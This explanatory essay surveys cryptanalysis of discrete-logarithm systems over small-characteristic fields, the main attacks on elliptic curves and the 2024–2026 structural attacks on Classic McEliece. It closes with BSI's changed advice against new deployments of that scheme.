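Even experts who followed the new work closely found it hard to tell which systems were still safe. *Weakness of F_{3^{6·509}} for Discrete Log Crypto* (Adj, Menezes and colleagues, 2013) showed in August that a field of characteristic 3 used for pairings was weak. Their preliminary analysis suggested that the new algorithm was ineffective against a 4,892-bit field, which they thought might still offer 128-bit security. About six months later, *Breaking '128-bit Secure' Supersingular Binary Curves* (Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, 2014) reduced the estimate to 59 bits. An attack of 2⁵⁹ steps would take about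 18 years on one computer performing a billion steps per second, or a week on a thousand of them.

Granger and colleagues completely broke a second system with the same rating, based on a genus-two curve, by computing logarithms in its 4,404-bit field. The earlier analysis had put the system's security at 94.6 bits. Pairings remained usable because designers could choose curves that lead to fields of large characteristic.

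### Why prime fields have held

Diffie–Hellman key exchange normally uses prime fields, where the best known method for computing discrete logarithms is still a version of the number field sieve. In December 2019, Fabrice Boudot and co-authors computed a logarithm modulo a 795-bit prime in about 3,100 core-years. This was still the prime-field record when Granger and colleagues published their 30,750-bit binary-field result in August 2020. Their computation took roughly the same amount of work for a field with almost 39 times as many bits.

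The attack on small characteristic uses a high-degree polynomial that is guaranteed to split into small factors and that reduces to something simple in the field. For a prime field, the attacker would need many huge integers that are products of small primes and leave small remainders modulo p, and nobody knows how to produce these systematically. Raising to the power q supplies the relations in small characteristic, but the corresponding operation in a prime field, raising to the power p, doesn't help because it leaves every element unchanged.

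The advantage shrinks gradually as the characteristic p grows. If p is about L[a] for some a below 1/3, the new algorithms take about L[a] steps, so they stop being an improvement when p reaches L[1/3]. In their survey, Granger and colleagues write that faster algorithms for prime fields will probably require fundamentally new ideas. Factoring, like the prime-field problem, involves integers rather than polynomials, and the 2013 work has not produced a faster method for it.

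### Why the attack took so long

The attack required little new mathematics. The factorisation of X^q − X is nineteenth-century algebra, and Barbulescu and colleagues describe the building blocks of their algorithm as elementary. In 2004, Antonia Bluher had published a count of the related polynomials that split completely, and the first group started from a version of the function field sieve that Joux and Reynald Lercier had published in 2006. The two groups made the discovery at nearly the same time, which suggests that the problem was within reach once researchers tried the right approach.

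Granger and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons why nobody had done so earlier. First, researchers analysed their algorithms by assuming that the polynomials in relations were no more likely than random ones to factor into polynomials of low degree. That assumption gave the same running times for polynomials as for integers, so nobody looked for polynomials that were more likely to factor this way. Second, Coppersmith's algorithm had made small characteristic unattractive for cryptography, and researchers turned to other fields until pairings revived interest.

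The second reason weakens the case as a warning about other assumptions, since cryptographers already considered these fields the weaker choice. In a 1985 survey, Odlyzko concluded that cryptographers should avoid binary fields altogether, because logarithms were much easier to compute in them than in prime fields. Granger and colleagues wrote in their later survey that users of pairings knowingly accepted less security per bit in return for what pairings could do.

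However, the designers had allowed for the known weakness by using 4,892 bits for 128-bit security, when the usual recommendation for prime fields was 3,072. This margin was large enough against the L[1/3] algorithms they knew about, but not against a method with a different growth rate. Odlyzko's advice would have kept users safe, but he based it on Coppersmith's algorithm, not on a prediction of the one that eventually broke these fields.

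## Elliptic curves, their weak classes and the attacks that failed

The 2013 algorithms work by splitting polynomials into smaller ones. On most elliptic curves, nobody knows a useful way to split points into smaller ones, so the best known attack without a quantum computer works in any group. Designers therefore expect a 256-bit curve to be about as secure as a 3,072-bit prime field.

### The problem and the generic attack

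An elliptic curve over a prime field consists of the solutions (x, y) of an equation y² = x³ + Ax + B modulo p, plus one extra point that acts as zero. Three points add up to zero if they lie on a straight line, and the negative of (x, y) is (x, −y). For example, the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 has 19 points, including zero. The multiples of P = (5, 1) are 2P = (6, 3), 3P = (10, 6), 4P = (3, 1) and so on, up to 19P = 0.

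In the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, the attacker receives two points on a curve, P and Q = aP, and has to find the integer a. For example, on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 with P = (5, 1), if Q = (0, 6), then a = 7. Computing aP from a is easy even for a 256-bit a, because repeated doubling needs at most about 512 point additions.

An attacker can compute random combinations of P and Q until two are equal. For instance, if 2P + 3Q = 16P + Q, then 2Q = 14P and Q = 7P. In a group with a prime number r of points, finding a match takes about 1.25√r attempts on average. John Pollard's rho method avoids storing all the points by making each one determine the next. Two sequences that reach the same point stay together from then on, so computers working in parallel need to report only occasional marked points. Treating each point and its negative as one reduces the work to about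 0.89√r.

For a 256-bit curve, that is about 3 × 10³⁸ additions. A billion computers, each performing a billion additions per second, would need almost ten trillion years. Public computations have been far smaller. *Brace for impact* (2025) lists milestones such as a 112-bit prime-field curve, which researchers broke on PlayStation 3 consoles in 2009, and a binary-field curve of roughly 117 bits from the mid-2010s. It also lists an attack on Bitcoin's 256-bit curve that only had to search a 114-bit interval of possible keys. A 256-bit curve requires 2⁷² times as much work as a 112-bit one.

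Attackers can save some work by targeting many keys on the same curve. Galbraith and Gaudry (2015), in *Recent progress on the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem*, explain that finding L keys takes about √(2rL) additions, so finding a million keys takes only about 1,100 times as many additions as finding one. But they know of no way to find any one of the million with less work than it takes to find a key chosen in advance.

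Victor Shoup proved that any algorithm that uses the group only by adding and comparing points needs at least on the order of √r steps. This lower bound needs no unproven assumption, but it doesn't cover attacks that use the points' coordinates, as all the attacks below do.

### Three weak classes

The pairing attack of Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone turns Q = aP into h = g^a in a field with p^k elements. The embedding degree k is the smallest positive integer for which r divides p^k − 1. In the example above, 19 first divides 17^k − 1 at k = 9. On a 256-bit curve with k = 2, the attacker has to compute a logarithm in a 512-bit field, which is feasible with index calculus. On a typical curve k is enormous. For Bitcoin's curve it is about 2 × 10⁷⁶, so no computer could store even one element of the field. Designers exclude this attack by checking that r doesn't divide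 p^k − 1 for any small k, for instance up to 100.

An elliptic curve modulo a prime p is anomalous if it has exactly p points. In the late 1990s Nigel Smart, Igor Semaev, and Takakazu Satoh with Kiyomichi Araki found that discrete logarithms on such curves are easy to compute. To find a from the points P and Q = aP, the attacker extends their coordinates to numbers modulo p² that still satisfy an equation for the curve, then multiplies both points by p. Both results are zero modulo p, because p is the size of the group. Modulo p² they usually leave a remainder, and these remainders add like ordinary numbers modulo p. Q's remainder is therefore a times P's, and one division gives a. Joux and Vitse note that lifting points in this way has worked only for subgroups whose size is a power of p, so designers can avoid this attack by checking that the curve doesn't have p points.

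Pierrick Gaudry, Florian Hess and Nigel Smart turned Weil descent into an attack on elliptic curves over a field with qⁿ elements. Each element of that field can be written as n elements of the smaller field with q elements, so one equation over the large field becomes n equations over the small one. The attacker looks for a more complicated curve over the small field whose group contains the original problem. Index calculus works in that group because the group's elements correspond to polynomials, which can be factored. The method is fast only if the new curve's genus, a measure of its complexity, is small, but the genus usually grows exponentially with n. Designers avoid the vulnerable cases by using prime fields, or fields with 2ⁿ elements where n is prime.

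An attacker can often move a problem to a related curve that is more vulnerable to Weil descent. The related curve has the same number of points, so moving to it doesn't help with the pairing or anomalous-curve attacks.

### Xedni calculus

In September 1998 Joseph Silverman announced an attack on ordinary prime-field curves, which he describes in *The Xedni Calculus and the Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem* (1999). Neal Koblitz showed that the attack could be adapted to factoring and to discrete logarithms in prime fields. *Analysis of the Xedni Calculus Attack* (Jacobson, Koblitz and colleagues, 2000) reports that most people doubted the attack would be efficient, but nobody could rule out that it ran in polynomial time.

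Silverman takes between two and nine random combinations of P and Q and replaces their coordinates with rational numbers that agree with them modulo p. He then finds a curve over the rational numbers that passes through the new points and reduces to the original curve modulo p. If the new points satisfy a relation, such as 3P₁ − 2P₂ + P₃ = 0, the same relation holds modulo p and reveals a. Most sets of rational points satisfy no relation, so he improves the odds by choosing curves with unusually few points modulo small primes. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture suggests that such curves have fewer independent rational points.

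Jacobson and colleagues found that, under plausible conjectures, if the rational points satisfy any relation, they satisfy one whose coefficients are below a bound that doesn't depend on p. Random points modulo p rarely satisfy such a relation. With four points on a 256-bit curve, the smallest relation usually has coefficients of around 2⁶⁴. The attack therefore succeeds with probability at most C/p for some constant C, so for large p it is much slower than Pollard's method.

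The constant C is so large that the theorem doesn't fully rule out the attack at real key sizes. Rough estimates of C are 10³⁸ for five points, 10⁵⁴ for six and 10¹⁰⁰ for nine. At 256 bits, p is about 10⁷⁷, so the theorem shows that the attack is slower than Pollard's with up to five points, but it doesn't show this for more. The curves also become unwieldy as points are added. Even for p around 10⁵⁰, six points would require a discriminant (a number computed from the curve's coefficients) of at least 10,000 digits.

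Jacobson and colleagues also tested small cases. They generated 200,000 curves through four points and found relations on 10,698 of them. More than 99% of the coefficients in these relations were between −2 and 2, and none exceeded 8 in absolute value. When they used larger coordinates, the coefficients became even smaller. A full implementation of the attack had little success even for 8-bit primes.

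### Summation polynomials

In 2004 Semaev proposed a more direct way to use index calculus. His m-th summation polynomial is zero at x₁, …, x_m exactly when some points with those x-coordinates add up to zero. The third is

S₃ = (x₁ − x₂)²x₃² − 2((x₁ + x₂)(x₁x₂ + A) + 2B)x₃ + (x₁x₂ − A)² − 4B(x₁ + x₂).

On the example curve, P + 2P − 3P = 0, so S₃(5, 6, 10) should be zero modulo 17. The formula gives 100 − 7,120 + 696 = −6,324, which is −372 · 17.

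To find relations, the attacker chooses a factor base of points whose x-coordinates are small in some sense. She computes a random combination R of P and Q, then looks for small x₁, …, x_m that make S_{m+1}(x₁, …, x_m, x(R)) zero. In the example, suppose the factor base is the points with x at most 6, and R = (10, 6). Setting x₃ = 10 in S₃ gives an equation with the solution x₁ = 5, x₂ = 6, which leads to the relation R = (5, 1) + (6, 3). As in finite fields, linear algebra on enough relations gives the logarithm. The hard part is solving the equations, because S_m has degree 2^(m−2) in each variable.

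Gaudry and Claus Diem found a way to solve them for curves over fields with qⁿ elements. Their factor base consists of the roughly q points whose x-coordinates lie in the field with q elements. Splitting the equation as in Weil descent gives n equations in n unknowns, and about one R in n! has a solution. For fixed n, Gaudry's heuristic estimate is about q^(2−2/n) steps, compared with q^(n/2) for Pollard's method. With n = 4 and a 256-bit group, that is 2⁹⁶ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but Vanessa Vitse (2009), in *Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem*, notes that the estimate leaves out a constant factor that is exponential in n². Antoine Joux and Vitse combined Weil descent with a similar decomposition to attack a 149-bit group on a curve over a field with p⁶ elements, where Pollard's method would have needed about 2⁷⁴ steps.

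Diem also proved, without heuristic assumptions, that the problem takes only subexponential time, L[2/3], for an infinite sequence of fields in which n grows roughly like √(log q). He later extended the range to n of about log q. These results don't cover prime fields or fields with 2ⁿ elements for prime n, the two kinds that standards recommend.

### The dispute over binary curves

In *On Polynomial Systems Arising from a Weil Descent* (2012), Petit and Quisquater claimed a subexponential attack on all curves over fields with 2ⁿ elements, including those where n is prime. They restrict the x-coordinates in the factor base to a set closed under addition, which turns each summation polynomial into n equations in about n unknown bits. They solve these with a Gröbner basis algorithm, which multiplies the equations by terms, treats each product of unknowns as a new unknown, and eliminates unknowns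 as in linear algebra. If this doesn't give a solution, the algorithm repeats the process with products of higher degree.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the highest degree the algorithm reaches, called the degree of regularity. With 160 unknown bits, there are about 26 million products of four bits and 820 million products of five. Petit and Quisquater could not calculate this degree for large n, so they used the first fall degree, the degree at which terms first cancel unexpectedly. For example, multiplying xy + z = 0 by x would normally give an equation of degree 3, but x² = x for bits, so the result is xy + xz = 0, which has degree 2. Such cancellations often mean the algorithm is close to finishing.

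They proved that the first fall degree is at most m² + 1 when each relation splits R into m points, and assumed that the degree of regularity is about the same. Under that assumption, the attack runs in time 2^(c·n^(2/3)·log n) for a constant c below 2. They tested the assumption on summation polynomials only at n = 11 and n = 17. Even if it holds, the attack would be faster than Pollard's method only for n above about 2,000. At n = 160, they estimated that it would take 2¹⁷¹ steps, compared with about 2⁸⁰ for Pollard's method.

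*New algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves* (Semaev, 2015) replaces the high-degree polynomial with a chain of copies of S₃, linked by extra unknowns. Under the same kind of assumption, this lowers the running time to 2^(n^(1/2+o(1))), according to *Complexity of ECDLP under the First Fall Degree Assumption* (Nagao, 2015).

Kosters and Yeo (2015), in *Notes on summation polynomials*, showed that the first fall degree can be misleading. Most binary curves have a simple rule that assigns each point a bit based on its x-coordinate, so that the bit of a sum is the sum of the bits. This rule makes the quadratic terms cancel in one combination of the equations from S₃, leaving a linear equation. The first fall degree is therefore usually 2 for every n, but the degree of regularity rose in their experiments:

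| n | First fall degree | Degree of regularity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 16 | 2 | 3 |
| 17, 20 and 30 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 | 2 | at least 5 |

The computation at n = 40 ran out of memory after using 38 GB. With Semaev's choice of factor base, the degree was still 4 at n = 40 but reached 5 at n = 45.

Kosters and Yeo also showed that the assumption would imply P = NP, an implausible result, if suitable curves can be constructed efficiently. A high-order summation polynomial is zero at given x-coordinates when signs can be chosen for the corresponding points so that they add up to zero. If such curves can be constructed, deciding whether those signs exist is NP-complete, by a reduction from subset sum. Semaev's chain turns this problem into equations with first fall degree 2. If their degree of regularity were also bounded, the problem could be solved in polynomial time. Kosters and Yeo add that the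 NP-completeness doesn't make discrete logarithms hard, because it also applies to anomalous curves, where discrete logarithms are easy to compute.

*Last fall degree, HFE, and Weil descent attacks on ECDLP* (Huang, Kosters and Yeo, 2015) proposed a replacement, the last fall degree, which gives proven bounds on the running time. It showed that the last fall degree is small for another cryptosystem, HFE, but nobody had found a useful bound for elliptic curves. *On the first fall degree of summation polynomials* (Kousidis and Wiemers, 2019) improved Petit and Quisquater's bound on the first fall degree, but a lower running time still depends on the disputed assumption. Galbraith and Gaudry's survey found no consensus on whether a subexponential algorithm exists for binary curves, and noted that none of the proposals was practical at key sizes in use, even on the most optimistic assumptions.

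### Why prime-field curves resist

Bitcoin's curve and most others in use are defined over prime fields. A prime field has no smaller field inside it and no suitable sets closed under addition, so attackers can't split the equations as they do for extension fields. For prime fields, Semaev originally suggested a factor base of points whose x-coordinates are small integers. There are enough of these points, but nobody knows an efficient way to write a given point as a sum of them. In the multiplicative group of a prime field, an attacker can find a relation by factoring an integer, but adding points on a curve mixes their coordinates in a way that has no useful connection with factoring.

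Galbraith and Gaudry also considered adapting the 2013 attack on finite fields. That attack got many relations from an identity that writes X^q − X as a product of linear factors. The identity has a direct counterpart on a curve, but it yields only the fact that every point and its negative add up to zero. The finite-field attack also used a large family of substitutions to produce new relations from the same identity, whereas a curve has very few symmetries.

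These failed attacks are better evidence than the absence of successful ones, because researchers know why they fail. Reviving xedni calculus would require finding rational points whose relations have large coefficients, which would contradict the conjectures behind Jacobson and colleagues' theorem. The obstacle to summation polynomials over prime fields is weaker, because nobody has proved that a good factor base or a fast decomposition method doesn't exist. A mathematician who found both would have an index calculus attack on the curves in use. She might also find an attack that uses neither rational points nor a factor base.

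In July 2026, Mahalanobis tried such an approach in *A Guess and Determine Attack on the Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem*. He reduces the problem to finding a square block with determinant zero inside a matrix, guessing part of the solution and computing the rest. The method works for any curve over any field, but he writes that it poses "no security risk" at present. In October, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* still listed Pollard-type methods, with roughly square-root running time, as the best known attacks without a quantum computer. AI agents have helped shrink the quantum circuits that would break Bitcoin's curve, but those circuits implement Shor's algorithm, so they don't help an attacker with a conventional computer.

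## McEliece encryption, from random codes to the attacks of 2024–2026

Robert McEliece's encryption scheme of 1978 is almost as old as RSA. No efficient quantum attack on it is publicly known, and for decades other attacks improved only marginally. In August 2026, four researchers published a much faster way to recognise its public keys, and within weeks others proposed ways to recover private keys from them. Nobody has publicly recovered a full-size key. But the German security agency BSI, which had recommended the scheme since 2020, now advises against using it in new systems.

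### The 1978 scheme

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the recipient can correct transmission errors. For example, a code can extend four bits, m₁ to m₄, to seven by appending the sums m₁ + m₂ + m₃, m₁ + m₂ + m₄ and m₁ + m₃ + m₄, modulo 2. The message 1011 becomes the codeword 1011001. Any two codewords differ in at least three places, so if one bit flips, the original is still the closest codeword.

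Finding the closest codeword seems to be hard for long codes, unless they have a special structure. McEliece used Goppa codes, which have one. Alice picks distinct elements α₁, …, αₙ of a field with 2^m elements and an irreducible polynomial g of degree t. The codewords are the strings of n bits c₁, …, cₙ for which

c₁/(x − α₁) + … + cₙ/(x − αₙ) ≡ 0 modulo g(x).

If up to t bits flip, the sum changes from zero to σ′/σ, where σ is the polynomial whose roots are the α's at the flipped positions and σ′ is its derivative. Anyone who knows g and the α's can efficiently solve for σ and correct the errors.

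Alice mixes the rows of a matrix so that it looks random, then publishes it. Bob uses the matrix to encode his message as a codeword and deliberately flips t random bits, errors that Alice can remove and Eve supposedly can't. The smallest version of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the scheme, is mceliece348864, with n = 3,488, k = 2,720 message bits and t = 64 errors. Its public key takes 261,120 bytes, compared with 800 for the smallest version of ML-KEM. The ciphertext takes only 96 bytes, because the secret is the error pattern and Bob sends just a 768-bit checksum of it.

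The scheme is secure if random linear codes are hard to decode with this many errors and if nobody can efficiently tell Alice's matrix from a random one. If Eve could decrypt with Alice's matrix but not with a random matrix, she could tell the two apart by checking whether her decryption worked.

The second assumption is stronger than necessary. The Classic McEliece team relies only on one-wayness, meaning that nobody can recover a random plaintext from the public key and the ciphertext. Daniel Bernstein explained the difference for the team in the discussion that followed Randriam (2024), *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding*. For comparison, RSA keys are easy to tell from random integers, most of which have small factors, but this doesn't help anyone decrypt RSA messages. However, if someone could distinguish McEliece keys from random codes, the difficulty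 of decoding random codes would no longer imply that the scheme is secure.

### Decoding random codes

In 1962 Eugene Prange proposed a simple way to decode without knowing any structure in the code. Suppose Bob flips the third bit of 1011001 and Eve sees 1001001. She picks four positions and hopes that they contain no error. The first four give the message 1001, whose codeword, 1001100, differs from what she received in two places, so she rejects it. She then tries positions 1, 2, 4 and 7, which give her three message bits and an equation for the remaining one. Solving it gives 1011, whose codeword differs from what she received in only one place, so she has found the message.

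For mceliece348864, Eve has to pick 2,720 positions that avoid all 64 errors, and a random pick succeeds about once in 2¹⁴³ attempts. Every error has to fall among the other 768 positions, which are 22% of the total, so each additional error multiplies the expected number of attempts by about 4.5.

*Quantum Information Set Decoding Algorithms* (Kachigar and Tillich, 2017) describes all the best decoding algorithms as improvements of Prange's. These algorithms, known as information-set decoding, allow a few errors among the chosen positions. A choice with exactly two errors is about 30,000 times as likely as one with none, but the errors could be in any of 3.7 million pairs of positions. Jacques Stern's 1989 method splits the positions into two halves and looks for matching entries in two lists of partial sums. It covers half of the pairs with lists of only 1,360 entries each. Later variants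 allow more errors and use more lists.

Together, these ideas have saved little computation at McEliece's error rates. In April 2025, Bernstein reported on his cr.yp.to blog that attacking mceliece348864 takes 2^156.96 bit operations with ideas from the 1980s and 2^150.59 with current ones, a reduction by a factor of about 80 in more than three decades. Bernstein is a member of the Classic McEliece team, but the figures come from a program that simulates the attacks and counts their operations.

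Randriam notes that Prange's algorithm takes about c^(n/log n) steps, where the constant c depends only on the proportion of message bits, and that dozens of later papers have left c, and so the growth rate, unchanged. The newer variants have a smaller exponent for codes where a fixed proportion of the bits is wrong, but in McEliece's scheme the number of errors, t, grows only like n/log n. In 2016 Rodolfo Canto Torres and Nicolas Sendrier proved that with so few errors, the exponents of all the variants then known have the same leading term as that of Prange's algorithm.

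A quantum computer could use Grover's search to reduce 2¹⁴³ attempts to about 2⁷¹, each involving solving a large linear system. Ordinary computers broke McEliece's original parameters, n = 1,024 and t = 50, in 2008. Users could respond by choosing longer codes.

### Early attempts to find the hidden code

McEliece argued that Eve could not guess the secret code because there were too many possibilities, about 10¹⁴⁹ choices of g with his parameters. But a large number of keys is weak evidence of security. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet newspaper readers solve such ciphers as puzzles.

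Mixing the rows of the matrix changes which message belongs to which codeword, but not the set of codewords. Any algebraic relations among the columns therefore survive, and structural attacks work by finding them. In 2010 researchers found a distinguisher that worked only when t was very small. According to Randriam, structural attacks before 2024 either did not apply to the codes in use or were about as slow as trying every private key.

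Randriam's syzygy distinguisher treats the columns as points in space. It looks for polynomials that are zero at all of them, then relations among those polynomials, then relations among the relations (called syzygies). Goppa codes have more of these relations than random codes. The method's running time is exponential in n(log log n)³/(log n)², which grows slightly more slowly than the n/log n of generic decoding. This asymptotic advance depends on an unproven heuristic, and the method would take about 2⁵²⁹ steps for mceliece348864. Bernstein pointed out in reply that Eve could recover the key much faster by trying all 2²⁵⁶ random seeds from which Alice might have generated it.

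Tobias Hemmert of BSI and Andreas Wiemers then found a more efficient test. They used polynomials that vanish to higher order at each column, meaning their derivatives are zero there too. In *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* (June 2026), Hemmert used these polynomials to recover private keys for small codes. He conjectured that doing the same for Classic McEliece would take about as much computation as the distinguisher, which still required far more than the intended security level.

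That month Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues (2026) also published a key-recovery method, in *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem*. In the first version of the abstract, they claimed that the attack "breaks the scheme", but they removed that sentence within days to avoid misunderstanding. They estimate that distinguishing a mceliece348864 key takes between 2⁴⁵⁴ and 2⁶¹⁰ operations, depending on the linear algebra algorithm.

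The Classic McEliece Team replied in *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026), accepting the conjectures for the sake of argument but objecting to the demonstrations. The largest key that Briaud and colleagues recovered had n = 482 and t = 7, and recovering it took 64,000 seconds. Generic decoding software from 2008 decrypts a message encrypted under a key of that size in 0.17 seconds on one processor core. This comparison was a strong answer to every structural attack known at the time.

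### The hold-out distinguisher

Six weeks later, *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) presented a distinguisher that takes n^(O(log n)) steps. Points in the plane illustrate the idea. The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16) all lie on the parabola y = x². No other curve of degree two passes through all five, so they determine the parabola, which also passes through (5, 25). If the six points were random, the curve through the first five would almost certainly miss the sixth. One can therefore detect hidden structure by holding out one point and trying to predict it from the others.

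The columns of a Goppa key lie on a hidden curve of higher degree. There are polynomials f₁, …, f_k of degree at most n − 2t − 1, unknown to Eve, such that column j equals (f₁(αⱼ), …, f_k(αⱼ)) up to a scaling factor. Suppose Eve holds out one column and finds a polynomial P in k variables, with every term of degree d, that is zero at all the others. Substituting the f's into P gives a polynomial in x of degree at most d(n − 2t − 1). If it has more than d(n − 2t − 1) roots, it is the zero polynomial, so P is also zero at the held-out column.

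One root per column is not enough, because d must be at least 2 and n − 2t − 1 is more than half of n. Eve therefore also requires all derivatives of P of order below s to vanish at the columns, so that each column counts as s roots. She can also shorten the code by keeping only the codewords that are zero at certain positions and then deleting those positions. This lowers n, k and the degree of the f's by the same amount.

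For example, she can shorten a mceliece348864 key to 1,018 columns with 250 entries each. The f's then have degree at most 889. With d = 8 and s = 7, substituting them into P gives a polynomial of degree at most 7,112 that has at least 7 × 1,017 = 7,119 roots, so P must be zero at the held-out column. For a random matrix, P need not be zero there, and the test fails with a fixed probability, so Eve repeats it with other columns until she is confident. To find P, she must solve a linear system with about 340 trillion unknown coefficients.

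The running time is quasi-polynomial because d only has to be slightly larger than m/2, and m, the length of a field element in bits, grows like log n. P has at most about n^d coefficients, which is n^(O(log n)).

Ivezic's *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026) estimates that the distinguisher takes from 2¹¹⁴ bit operations for the smallest Classic McEliece keys to 2¹²⁴ for the largest. Counted the same way, generic decoding takes 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷. Unlike its predecessors, the distinguisher needs no unproven assumption about random codes. But it would need 13 to 380 exabytes of storage, which its designers did not try to reduce.

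Ghoshal and colleagues came across the attack while trying to build a protocol for private information retrieval, which lets a client fetch a database entry without revealing which one. In protocols of this type, the client hides its request among points on a secret curve, and the server must not be able to recognise the curve. The researchers noticed that a McEliece public key has the same form as the client's queries, so an attack that had broken such protocols could be turned into a distinguisher.

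They also proposed a way to decrypt messages. Eve adds the ciphertext to the public matrix as an extra row and applies the hold-out test to each column. Columns without an error still fit the hidden curve, and she can recover the message from them. The researchers proved that the test accepts error-free columns, but not that it always rejects columns with an error. It rejected them in 1,769 of 1,800 trials. The researchers could not run the whole attack even on the smallest suitable Goppa code, because that requires solving a linear system with about 2²⁷ unknowns.

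According to Ivezic's summary of the researchers' own account, they found the main results by trial and error, without AI. They then used OpenAI's Codex to check the results, improve the concrete efficiency, draft some of the proofs and program the decryption experiments. AI therefore contributed more to the estimates of the computation required than to the idea itself.

### Disputed estimates for key recovery

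Unlike a distinguisher, an attack that recovers the private key would contradict the team's claim of one-wayness. *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (Vedenev, submitted 20 August 2026) describes such an attack. The polynomials that Eve finds in the hold-out test are zero along the hidden curve, so they contain information about its shape. Vedenev uses a small sample of them to reconstruct a short piece of the curve around one point. From this he builds a related code with the same α's but a much simpler structure, for which an efficient attack has existed since 1992. Linear algebra then gives the rest of the key.

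Six days later, *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* (Apon, 2026) argued that the first version would not work as claimed. Vedenev had assumed that each additional held-out column would supply about k²/2 new equations, but in Apon's experiments the later columns supplied only one each. He traced this to a (2t + 3)-dimensional family of false solutions, whose dimension each column can reduce by at most one. For the largest keys, where t = 128, the attack would then need more than 259 columns and over 2¹⁵⁰⁰ bit operations.

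Vedenev revised the attack in October and says none of Apon's objections apply to the new version. He now estimates that it takes 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ bit operations, about as many as a single run of the distinguisher. The estimate still depends on the assumption that certain systems of equations have enough independent members, which he has tested only on small codes. Apon found a mistaken assumption of this kind in the first version, so success on small codes is limited evidence for large ones.

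*Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026) gives higher figures in an itemised estimate last revised in September. This estimate also depends on the assumption that Eve's tests single out enough of the correct α's.

| Attack | Result | Estimated bit operations, across the Classic McEliece key sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Information-set decoding | Decrypts one message | 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷ |
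| Higher-order vanishing | Recognises a key, perhaps recovers it | 2²⁹⁸ to 2⁶⁹¹ |
| Hold-out test, Ghoshal and colleagues | Recognises a key | 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ |
| Hold-out attack, Saarinen | Recovers a key | 2¹²⁷ to 2¹⁴⁵ |
| Hold-out attack, Vedenev | Recovers a key | 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ |

The three hold-out estimates leave out the work of moving data between memory and processors, which could be the largest part of the attack. Saarinen's version needs 2⁵¹ to 2⁵⁹ bits of working memory, or roughly 350 terabytes to 77 petabytes, which large data centres have. But a simple iterative solver must read through its data about once per unknown. For the system with 340 trillion unknowns in the example above, this would take 11 million years at one pass per second. Solvers that handle many vectors at once need fewer passes.

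The lowest estimates would be alarming if not for the memory problem. Bernstein calculated that Bitcoin miners performed about 2¹¹² bit operations in 2024, which is 2,000 times the upper end of Vedenev's range.

Longer keys would also help much less against the hold-out distinguisher than against generic decoding. Moving from the smallest Classic McEliece keys to the largest multiplies the work of generic decoding by 2¹³⁶, but that of the distinguisher by only about 2¹⁰. Saarinen's estimates for the distinguisher are identical for mceliece6688128 and mceliece8192128, although the latter has 1,504 more columns. Both parameter sets use 13-bit field elements and correct 128 errors, and the attack discards most of the columns.

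### Keys recovered so far

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi published a set of challenge keys in 2023, which researchers have used to test their attacks. The institute named each challenge after its estimated security in bits, so TII-252 was supposed to take about 2²⁵² operations to break. Bernstein objected at the time that the keys had unusually small values of t, which makes algebraic attacks easier, and that the estimates were unreliable.

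Researchers have since recovered many of the keys. Vedenev recovered TII-173, TII-249 and TII-253, and nobody had solved the first two before. Saarinen's *HOVER* (2026) recovered five, including TII-252, by replacing the slow search in Hemmert's method with linear algebra. Saarinen credits a large language model with discovering the main shortcut. He found no indication that the method threatens Classic McEliece in its present form.

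Chai and Fan (2026), in *Packing Stern into L2*, report that a group publishing as MiniMax had recovered 94 of the 204 main challenge keys by November. MiniMax combined the two lines of attack by using information-set decoding to collect thousands of codewords with exactly 2t + 1 ones, then recovering the secret code from quadratic equations that these codewords satisfy. Chai and Fan moved the search to graphics processors and solved TII-228 in 19 minutes for about four dollars.

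The largest key attacked has mt = 153, where mt is the number of redundant bits in each codeword. The smallest Classic McEliece key has mt = 768. The algebra at the end of the attack takes under a minute, but finding the codewords becomes exponentially harder as t grows. The largest key attacked has t = 17, while Classic McEliece uses t of at least 64. These results show that the attack can recover the secret structure of small codes, but they do not directly test the hold-out estimates at full size.

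### The ISO standard and BSI's advice

The new attacks appeared shortly after ISO (2026) added Classic McEliece to its encryption standard in June 2026, together with ML-KEM and the lattice scheme FrodoKEM. BSI had also supported Classic McEliece for years. *The McEliece cryptosystem*, a website that collects endorsements, quotes the agency as calling Classic McEliece and one other scheme the "most conservative choices" in 2021. In 2026, the agency repeated that Classic McEliece was suitable for protecting confidential information in the long term.

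By 2 October, BSI had changed its advice. Ivezic's *Classic McEliece* (2026) reports that the agency advises against new deployments because researchers now estimate that key recovery takes less computation than the claimed security level implies. It also reports that no practical attack exists. finanzen.at's *Post-Quanten-Krypto* (2026) likewise reports that the warning applies at least to new projects.

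In 2024 Bernstein, a member of the Classic McEliece team, argued that the syzygy distinguisher required more computation than generic decoding and that the system's security did not depend on its keys looking random. The first argument fails against the hold-out distinguisher. The second still holds, but it is no defence if Vedenev's or Saarinen's key-recovery attack works.

Existing McEliece users are often also protected by a second algorithm. The BSI's 2026 situation report, *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, recommends combining conventional and quantum-safe algorithms so that breaking one does not immediately expose the data. The VPN provider Mullvad combines Classic McEliece with ML-KEM. Ivezic considers this better for long-term secrets than a combination with elliptic curves, which a future quantum computer could break.

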